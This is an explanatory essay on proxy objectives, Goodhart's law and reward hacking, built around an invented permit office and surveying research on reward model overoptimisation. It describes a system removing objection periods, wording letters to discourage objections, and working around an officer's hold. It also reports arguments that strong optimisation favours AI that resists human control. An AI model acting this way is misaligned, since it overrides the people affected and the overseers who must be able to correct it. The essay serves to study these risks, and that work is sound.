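# Proxy objectives and human deliberation: why an optimising system may treat people's judgement as an obstacle

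## The argument in brief, and the terms it uses

A proxy objective is a stated or learned measure that a system optimises in place of what the people who deployed it want. Deliberation is people weighing reasons, alone or together, before they make or confirm a decision. The two conflict when deliberation lowers the system's score on the measure and the score leaves out the benefits of deliberation. The system may then raise its score most by giving people less time to think, making their judgements more alike, or weakening their power to object. This argument concerns what raises the score, so it does not assume that the system has any view of people.

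In an invented example, a town's permit office handles 1,000 building applications a year. Each one goes through 10 days of checks and then 50 days in which neighbours can read the plans and object, so a decision takes 60 days. Applicants complain about the wait, so the office gives a software system authority over the procedure and tells it to minimise the average number of days to a decision.

If a share p of applications go through the objection period, the average wait is 10 + 50p days. Every ten applications that skip the period lower the average by half a day. If all of them skip it, the average falls to 10 days, which saves 50,000 days of waiting across the year's applicants. The system could speed up the checks instead, but even if they took no time, the average would still be 50 days. Most of the available improvement therefore comes from skipping the period in which people can object.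 Nobody at the office asked for the period to be removed, but nobody wrote down that it should stay, presumably because that seemed too obvious.

The office's *intended objective* is everything its staff want from the system, including what they never wrote down. They want quick permits, but they also want no extension to block a neighbour's only window. The proxy is the average number of days to a decision. The neighbour's light is an *omitted feature* because it matters to the intended objective but does not appear in the proxy. *Optimisation* is the search for options that score well, and *optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely the system searches.

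Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the standard machine learning objective as L(θ) = E(θ) + λΩ(θ), where E measures performance on the available data, Ω favours simpler or more robust solutions, and λ sets the weight between them. Training chooses the parameters θ that minimise L. Anything the developer wants that is in neither term has no direct effect on the result. They distinguish the gap between what the developer intends and the function the developer writes from the gap between that function and what the trained model does. The second gap comes from three errors, which arise because data are finite, models have limited capacity and the search stops short of the best solution. Each error is zero or greater, so the model satisfies its written objective only if all three are zero, which Maier and colleagues argue does not happen in practice.

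A proxy can be a measure that somebody wrote or one that a model learned in training. The permit example has only the written kind, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The training gap could also help the neighbours, because a system that had learned the office's habits along with its target might leave the objection period alone for reasons that aren't in its objective.

### Five premises

The general argument runs as follows.

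1. The objective omits what deliberation is for.
2. Deliberation costs score.
3. The system has options that reduce deliberation.
4. Nothing else in the objective or its constraints makes those options dearer.
5. The system searches hard enough to find them.

If all five hold, the system will tend to choose an option that reduces deliberation. We say "tend" because the system may pursue bigger gains elsewhere first, or may be limited in how many changes it can make. In that case, deliberation is an *obstacle*, which here means anything whose removal would raise the expected score on the objective being pursued. Whether something is an obstacle depends on the objective, so the fifty days that are an obstacle to a low average also protect the person next door.

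Premise 1 can be false in two ways. The office might already score what the period is meant to achieve, for example by counting permits that a court later overturns. Or the period might achieve nothing. If no neighbour has ever opened the plans and the files sit in a tray for fifty days, the objective omits nothing of value and abolishing the period is right. The average number of days is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which one applies.

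Someone who denies premise 2 holds that deliberation doesn't lower the score, or that it raises the score by at least as much as it lowers it. For example, if the clock kept running through appeals, and early objections prevented long appeals, cutting the period might raise the average.

Premise 3 concerns the system's authority and access. It looks like the easiest premise to check, but mistakes are easy to make. A system that only sorts incoming files cannot abolish anyone's right to object. A system that also writes the public notices can make them so dull that few people finish reading them, and one that classifies applications can put more of them into an exempt category for minor works. Neither action changes the rule. Reclassification lowers p and therefore the average, while dull notices reduce deliberation without changing either.

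Much of the practical work of prevention falls under premise 4. Suppose the office adds a penalty of C days to the score if the system abolishes the period. Keeping the period scores 60 and abolishing it scores 10 + C, so abolition still scores better with any penalty below 50. A penalty of 30, for example, only raises its score to 40. Banning abolition outright works better, but it still allows an objection period of one day, which gives an average of 11. Denying premise 4 therefore means claiming that the office has forbidden or sufficiently penalised a whole family of options, including ones that nobody there has thought of, which is a much stronger claim than that the office told the system to keep the period.

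Premise 5 fails for a system that only reorders the queue, since no ordering removes the objection period. That protection lasts until the office buys a system that searches more widely. Maier and colleagues base their policy conclusion on a similar worry, that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to work against the developer's intent. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how far they optimise. The five premises assume less, because even a shallow search is enough if abolishing the objection period is already among the system's options.

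### Four treatments of people

Deliberation is easy to confuse with variation and dissent, which often accompany it. *Variation* is the difference between people, or in one person over time, in what they judge good. *Dissent* is an expressed objection to a decision or goal, with or without the power to stop it. Two neighbours who would rate the same extension 2 and 9 out of 10 show variation, but there is no dissent until one of them writes to the office to object. People can also deliberate for weeks and end up agreeing. A system can reduce any one of these without reducing the others. For example, a five-minute hearing open to everybody allows almost no deliberation, but the differences and objections remain.

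Four kinds of conduct follow, and discussions of the subject go wrong when they treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

A system may count only the time people take and ignore their judgement. In the plain version of the permit case, the neighbours enter the calculation only as fifty days, so the score would be the same whether or not they objected, and whatever they said.

The system may treat disagreement between people as noise and average it out. Suppose the office replaces the objection period with a model that predicts how a typical neighbour would rate each plan, and grants a permit to any plan rated above 5. Two people live beside the site and would rate the plan 1. Eight live across the road and would rate it 8. The mean is 6.6, so the office grants the permit. Yet nobody on the street would rate the plan 6.6, and the two low ratings come from the households that would lose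 their light, not from errors in measuring a shared view. This is harder to spot than abolishing the objection period, because the office can say with some truth that it took the neighbours' opinions into account.

The system may change people's minds. Suppose the period and the right to object both remain, but the office lets the system close a case early if nobody has objected within a week. If the system also drafts the letters to neighbours, it gains from any wording that leads fewer of them to object. A clear letter that settles a mistaken fear would earn the same score as one that plays down the height of the wall. Maier and colleagues mention a related effect called performativity, in which a model changes the environment that supplies its data. Their example is a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what users do over time. They leave the effect out of their main argument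 because they consider the research too preliminary.

The system may also work around a refusal. If an officer has reviewed the file, refused the permit for now and placed a hold on it, a system that can reassign the file to a colleague, or issue the permit before the hold takes effect, still gets its early decision. This requires more of the system than abolition does, because its search has to cover ways past a particular person's action. It is also the only one of the four in which the system defeats a power that somebody has already used to stop the decision.

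Each of these actions takes a few days off an average, so a system indifferent to the neighbours would do this as readily as one built to harm them. The actions need different remedies, though, because a law that guarantees the right to object would block abolition but do nothing about the letters.

### Where the idea comes from

The part of the argument about measures comes from economics. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by measures of the money supply, called monetary aggregates. Each country picked the aggregate with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart concluded in *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper for a conference in Sydney, that a pattern found in past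 statistics is likely to break down when the authorities start using it to control the economy.

This became Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once somebody optimises it. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Later users of the law often omit the account's further point that an authority that has set a target may let manipulation pass so that it can claim to have met the target. For example, a manager who has just reported a ten-day average to the mayor has little incentive to ask what happened to the objections.

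Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade. He held that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, which resembles the permit office, an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, and the interviews became quick and ineffective.

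The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audit in British universities. She objected to more than inaccurate figures, arguing that audit has a life of its own that "jeopardizes the life it audits".

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern were all writing about people and institutions, who bend towards a target because they have budgets and reputations to protect. Software has neither. What carries over to machines is selection: a search that keeps whatever scores best will keep the options that exploit a gap in the measure, whether or not anyone had a motive to exploit it. (Economists and AI researchers have since distinguished several ways in which a measure and its purpose come apart.)

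The part about speed comes from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT and the author of *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that machines can finish a task long before anyone understands how they are doing it, so human criticism, though always possible in theory, may come too late to matter. Wiener stressed that people need both an off switch and the knowledge, in time, that they should use it. He compared a person without that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he does not sense the position of his limbs. In his industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.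 Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere once a machine has started had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

Wiener describes the danger that people are too slow to notice what a machine is doing and stop it. The five premises add a point that his paper does not spell out: when time counts against the score, the machine scores better by removing the slow people from the process. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory finds out too late, whereas the neighbours of the permit office lose their chance to say anything because the system did well on its measure.

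*Take Goodhart Seriously* combines the two lines of thought and draws the strongest conclusion from them. It argues that mechanisms of human control rule out some high-scoring courses of action, so strong optimisation favours systems that resist control, which eventually leads to an irreversible loss of control. Maier and colleagues make this conditional on systems that act with considerable independence and on *instrumental goals*, which are goals pursued because they help to achieve another goal. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether such goals are inevitable. Their conclusion therefore depends on that further step, but the five premises can hold without it.

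For ordinary government, the claim can be much weaker. Allocating housing or planning an energy transition involves conflicts between people's priorities as well as technical problems. Giving a tool a single objective to optimise settles much of such a conflict before anyone sees the output, even if the tool resists nobody. In the permit office example, whoever entered "average days to a decision" had already ranked speed above the neighbours' say, probably without noticing.

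## Goodhart's law: how optimisation separates a measure from its purpose

Goodhart and Campbell both reported that measures become unreliable under pressure, but neither gave a general account of how this happens. Some failures only make a system's results worse than they look, while others leave people worse off than they would have been without optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms of failure in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, can see only a measure of it, and accepts any option that scores above some threshold. Raising the threshold is a simple form of optimisation pressure.

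### Four mechanisms

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from error in the measure. Suppose the permit office runs many versions of its procedure for a month each, scores them, and keeps the winner. Each score is the version's true value plus an error, since some versions happen to get a month of garden sheds and others a month of disputed loft extensions. Let the value V and the error X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the winner score 3. Its expected value is the score multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from value:

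E[V | V + X = 3] = 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5

So on average, half of the winning score is error. If the error had variance 4, only a fifth of the score would be real, and the expected value would be 0.6.

Searching through more versions widens the gap between score and value. The best of 10 such versions has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected value of about 1.1, while the best of 1,000 has an expected score of about 4.6 and an expected value of about 2.3. The wider search gives the office a procedure that falls further short of its score but is better on average. When errors are distributed this way, the regressional mechanism alone never makes further optimisation harmful.

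Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. It suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because Bayes's theorem shows how far to discount each score for its error. Discounting can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. A version that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2, so the office should prefer it to the version that scored 3.

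*Extremal* Goodhart arises when optimisation reaches options unlike the ones where people saw the measure working. In the permit office, every application used to get the full 50 days for objections, so the average could fall only through faster checks, and any fall was an improvement. But an average below 50 days means that somebody has lost part of the objection period. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime, and distinguish it from the case where a learned rule was always too simple but looked right over the range of the data.

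*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. Past records may show that quick permits go with contented neighbours, because tidy applications for modest plans produce both. Suppose the system now marks slow files as incomplete and asks the applicants to resubmit them. This restarts the clock and lowers the average processing time, but the plans are as contentious as before. The correlation in the records was real, but it came from a shared cause that the system did not change.

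*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. For example, a builder learns that minor works skip the objection period, so he splits one large extension into three small applications. The average improves, but the neighbours hear nothing about the extension. The office can also create the other party's motive, for instance by paying a contractor for every day taken off the average. Manheim and Garrabrant call that a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that bounties on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

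The mechanisms often occur together. Abolishing the objection period is extremal, because it moves the average into a range nobody had observed, and causal, because it does so without improving the office's work. Random measurement error plays no part in this example, and such error alone gives no reason to expect a system to cut deliberation in particular.

### A score that rises while quality falls

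*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of the effect. It studies a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and developers optimise a language model for the reward model's score. Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This reference model, which they call "gold", labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised language models for the proxy score and scored the results with the reference model.

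They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training alters the language model itself. In both cases they tracked the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's, which is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives about 6 and choosing among 60,000 gives about 10. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the reference score R followed these curves:

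Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy model and the amount of its training data. As d grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the reference score peaked and then fell. In the best-of-n formula, the reference score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is lost by twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is lost by about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

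If the proxy's error had been purely regressional, as in the permit calculation, the reference score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of its fall to extremal Goodhart. In their example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will lengthen answers past the point where that is true. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contain apologies. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial effects, in which the language model actively manipulates its proxy, because their models were too weak. They warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger models.

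A bigger caveat is that the reference was also a model. The experiment shows that optimising a small model's score eventually lowers a larger model's score, but it doesn't measure any gap between the larger model's labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also say the results might not transfer to real settings, partly because reward models tend to resemble each other.

Later work has kept the general shape but revised the details. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the reference score. But a plain quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for a peak.

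Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In an idealised model, the values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain over the starting model can then be at most

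σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation does not raise this limit, because the data do not show which of the remaining options are better. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow roughly as log(pM).

Aouad and colleagues then tested the dependence on M, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest reference score each could reach. This peak followed √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, R² fell to about 0.95 or 0.96, and for the smallest proxy log M fitted just as well. Under either rule, the peak rises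 slowly with extra data. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. They have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or on training that changes the language model itself, so the caveat about Gao's reference still applies four years later.

True reward doesn't always peak and then fall as a proxy is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which overstates every answer by the same constant still ranks all of them correctly, so selecting harder on it does no damage. It cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. Which of these happens depends on whether the proxy's error favours the same behaviour that optimisation favours. The 2026 paper also reports that a change to a prompt raised a score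 for the quality of one system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new explanations used the expected vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.

### When a proxy cannot mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when improving a proxy can never make the true result worse. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two are unhackable, and a system can increase the proxy reward in any way without losing true reward.

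Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because leaving out one room is never enough to reverse a ranking.

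That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. The proxy gives the first robot 1 and the second 0.9, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include all the randomised ones, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two is constant. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, some small change in these frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other, and randomised policies make every such change possible. The same requirement holds even if the robot is limited to policies that score nearly the best on the proxy.

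Restricting a system to a finite set of policies can make a useful, unhackable proxy possible. Skalse and colleagues claimed that if at least two of the policies behave differently, some such proxy exists that is simpler or finer than the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action. If they do, any proxy that isn't constant either agrees with the true ranking completely or reverses it. Even when an unhackable proxy exists, someone would have to know the true reward to check that they had found one.

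By this standard the average number of days is hackable, but so is almost every measure in everyday use, including many that work well. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts behaviour that optimisation would never find. For example, a robot that solved climate change while learning to wash dishes would get a high true reward but a poor proxy score. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking.

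### Where the fall begins

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why optimising a proxy often raises the true reward before lowering it. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving through the interior in the proxy's direction increases both. Eventually the path meets a face and has to follow it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

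The permit office gives a version of this in two dimensions. Let x be the days saved on checks, up to 10, and let y be the days cut from the objection period, up to 50. The proxy is the total saving, x + y. Suppose that each day saved on checks is worth 1 to the town and each day cut from the objection period is worth −0.5, after allowing for what applicants gain. The true value is then x − 0.5y, and the directions in which the proxy and the true value increase fastest are about 72 degrees apart. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase x and y equally, which also raises the true value, from 0 to 5, until the checks take no time. After that, only y can grow. As the proxy continues to rise from 20 to 60, the true value falls, reaching zero when 20 days have been cut from the objection period and −15 when all 50 have.

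The result depends on how much a day of objections is worth to the town. If the objection period is worth nothing, the true value equals the proxy and never falls. If a day of it is worth more than 1 to the town, the true value falls from the first step.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. Their geometric analysis predicts that such falls become more likely as the angle between the two rewards widens and as optimisation pressure increases, and it provides a rule for stopping before true reward falls. The 19.3% depends on how they sampled worlds and rewards, so it does not estimate how often true reward would fall in deployed systems. The experiments do show that a clearly imperfect proxy can often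 be fully optimised without such a fall.

True reward may fall from its peak and still be higher than before optimisation, and a proxy that never tracked the true reward can hardly stop tracking it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, address both problems by defining reward hacking relative to a base policy, the ordinary behaviour that designers have in mind when they choose a measure. A proxy is *correlated* if it is positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy produces less true reward than the base policy did. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The true aim is less total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, but the correlation broke down under optimisation and the true reward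 fell below that of the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulated pandemic control, in blood glucose control and in chatbot training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

The three accounts can conflict on a single case. Suppose a law lets the permit office shorten the objection period by at most 15 days. The system then ends with a true value of 10 − 7.5 = 2.5.

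| Account | Test | Cuts of up to 15 days | No limit on cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Do the proxy and the true value rank any two options in opposite ways? | Yes | Yes |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Does the true value fall from its peak? | Yes, from 5 to 2.5 | Yes, from 5 to −15 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Does the true value end below the starting point of 0? | No | Yes |

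An office that only asked whether the town was better off than last year would find no fault with the 15-day cut, even though the neighbours would have lost days in which to object, and those days were worth more to the town than the time saved.

### Rare, enormous errors

The reassuring result of the regressional calculation depends on its assumption that errors are normally distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens when errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows. In the permit office, a heavy tail might come from faulty date entry. Most versions of the procedure have small errors in their scores, but a few produce files that record the permit as issued a century before the application arrived. If the office searches widely enough, the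 version with the best average will have that fault, and on its merits it will be no better than a version picked at random.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if value and error are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected value of options scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the outcome is only as bad as not optimising at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that the outcome is worse when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the top scores, a higher score then goes with a lower true value.

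Developers often penalise KL divergence to keep an optimised model close to the original, but Kwa and colleagues show that this can also fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces an answer scoring above 1,000 once in a billion answers. Making such answers occur once in 200 raises the average score by about 5 and adds less than 0.08 to the KL divergence. With a heavy tail, the same gain can come from rarer, larger errors, with even less divergence. If scores were normally distributed, the same shift would require a divergence of about 2,500. A model can therefore earn a very high proxy score and stay close to the original by this measure, yet be no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist but doubt that training would usually find them.

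With light tails, the result reverses. If value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit. To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two openly available reward models. The distributions looked roughly normal in most tests, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but the text they found added less than 0.03 to the reward at a KL divergence of more than 13. These results suggest that errors are light-tailed in those two models, both of which are small by current standards.

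Light tails may not protect the neighbours, though, because the reassuring theorem also requires value and error to be independent. Kwa and colleagues say that this condition seems to fail in practice. It fails in the two-dimensional permit example, where the proxy is x + y, the true value is x − 0.5y, and the error is the difference, 1.5y. Every day cut from the objection period raises the error and lowers the value. The error cannot exceed 75, so its tail is about as light as possible, yet the town still ends with a true value of −15. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the independence assumption, so it comes closer to covering cases like this. A separate theorem deals with objectives that omit a valued feature.

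### What the law predicts and what it leaves open

Goodhart's law makes it fairly safe to predict that when a system chooses options by an inexact score, the winning score will usually overstate the winner's value, and that a wider search will usually increase the overstatement. The true value may also fall, but under moderate optimisation pressure it often rises, as it did in the first part of Gao's curves and in most of Karwowski's simulated worlds.

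Maier and colleagues argue that under strong optimisation, the proxy and the developer's aims plausibly pull in opposite directions by default. That claim is stronger than this evidence supports, because Kwa and colleagues measured light tails and some proxies never turned down. Maier and colleagues have a better case for worrying that nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins. Gao and colleagues did predict a curve beyond their data, and Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for how far to optimise, but both teams had a reference score to check against. The permit office has only its average, so it cannot draw the curve or find its peak without a second measure of what neighbours lose.

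The law also doesn't specify what an optimising system will sacrifice. In the two-dimensional example, the system cut the whole objection period because it could not take any more days from the checks.

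## What happens to values the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a simplified world where everything people value draws on the same limited resources. In that world, a system that fully optimises an incomplete proxy reduces every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. This may or may not do harm. For deliberation, that depends on what it achieves and how much time and other resources it takes.

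### One budget for everything

The model represents the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. Each feature has a lower bound. A cost function C rises with every feature, and only combinations of features with C ≤ 0 are possible, so once resources are fully used, raising one feature means lowering another. The true value U also rises with every feature. The proxy rises with some of them and does not depend on the rest.

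The permit office fits this description with two features. Let S be the number of days cut from the old average wait of 60 days, and let D be the length of the objection period in days. Both come out of the same 60 days, so S + D ≤ 60. D cannot be negative, and the proxy is S alone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of these four features. Attention and screen space are limited, so the example caps the sum of the features' squares at 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because both are hard to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two at 6, for a true value of 16. If the system raises the measured features equally and cuts the others equally,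 the true value climbs to 20, with all four at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with the measured features at 7.07 and the others at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the true value eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two features they put in the proxy.

### Why omitted features fall to their lower bounds

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose the system has settled on the possible state with the highest proxy score, and some omitted feature is still above its lower bound.
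2. Lower that feature slightly. The cost falls, because cost rises with every feature. The score stays the same, because the proxy does not depend on this one.
3. Spend the saving on a feature that the proxy does include. The cost function has no sudden jumps, so some small increase will fit within the limit.
4. The score is now higher than it was in step 1, so that state did not have the highest score after all.

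In the permit office, each day cut from the objection period saves one more day, and the cuts continue until no days are left.

These steps do not use the true value U, so the result is the same whether people care a great deal about the omitted feature or hardly at all, and it does not show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state may even be the best one. Suppose a unit of speed and a unit of deliberation use the same resources, but the unit of speed is worth twice as much to everyone. The best plan is then to put all the resources into speed, which is what a system that maximises speed will do.

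In the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that NeurIPS published (2020), some referees thought the theorem followed mostly from its assumptions. In one referee's restatement, if moving in some direction always makes more of the score available elsewhere, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can. Another rejected the set-up because it assumes a system able to do almost anything, whereas engineers build and test systems for particular jobs. The proof does need the system to be able to lower the omitted feature and use what this frees to raise the score, which is premise 3 of the general argument.

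### Speed and deliberation in numbers

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example of both a loss and a gain. Two features, x and y, cannot be negative. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the true value is x + y, and the proxy is x. Neth's features are happiness and beauty, but the arithmetic is the same if x is speed and y is the quality of deliberation.

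The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Suppose the system starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources, and that it uses the remaining 4 before it cuts anything.

| Stage | Speed x | Deliberation y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Unused resources go to speed | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| The system cuts deliberation by a third | 4 | 2 | 6 |
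| Speed reaches its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Gaining the last quarter unit of speed reduces deliberation by two units, because each further gain in speed uses more resources than the one before. True value falls from 6 to about 4.25.

If the system instead starts at (2, 2), it uses only 8 units, so speed can rise to 4 before deliberation falls at all. This raises the true value from 4 to 6. The system then makes the same final trade as before, and the true value falls to about 4.25, which is slightly higher than at the start but much lower than 6.

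Neth defines two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best possible state and the state that maximises the proxy. It is about 2.4 from either starting point, and it is also the most that anyone should give up to find out the true value and optimise that instead. *Actual proxy loss* compares the final state with the status quo. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

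### When losing the omitted feature does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm is *compactness*. For every level of true value, however low, the set of all states that reach that level within the cost limit, ignoring the features' lower bounds, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without running out of resources or dropping below that level. They prove that compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can push true value below any level when an omitted feature has a low enough lower bound.

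Neth's example satisfies compactness, so lowering the minimum quality of deliberation far enough should make the outcome arbitrarily bad. If the quality can fall to −1, perhaps because a misleading hearing leaves neighbours worse informed than no hearing would, the true value ends at about 3.3. If it can fall to −10, the true value ends at about −5.7.

Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because the result depends on the proviso about lower bounds. If the bound is 0, compactness still holds, yet the system that starts at (2, 2) leaves people better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do state the proviso, but in their introduction they make the stronger claim that any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off from any starting point. In the permit office, an objection period cannot be shorter than zero days, so the true value cannot fall below −15.

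Neth also objects that the compactness condition is too strong, because it excludes any true value with a floor. If true value can never fall below 0, every feasible state has a true value of at least 0, and the set of feasible states is unbounded because it extends downwards without end. As an example, he passes x + y through a function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and a system that maximises speed still ends up in the corner with no deliberation, so the proxy misleads exactly as it did before, even though compactness now fails.

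He proposes two replacements.

*Minimal Balance* requires that, in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one feature omitted from the proxy stays above its lower bound. Fully optimising the proxy pushes all the omitted features to their lower bounds, so it cannot reach any of these states. Neth supports the condition by comparing features to parties bargaining over fixed resources. The proxy represents only some of the parties, and a fair settlement would not leave all the others with nothing.

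A stricter condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted feature is above its lower bound today and that every state with this feature at its lower bound is worse than today's. If so, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition holds at (3, 3), where the status quo is worth 6 and the best state without deliberation is worth 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where the status quo is worth only 4.

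The permit office satisfies both conditions, one or neither, depending on how much each day of objections is worth to the town. Each day cut was worth −0.5 in the earlier calculation, and changing that number gives the other cases.

| Effect on the town of each day cut | True value with no objection period | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −15 | Holds | Holds |
| −0.1 | 5 | Holds | Fails |
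| +1 (the period achieves nothing) | 60 | Fails | Fails |

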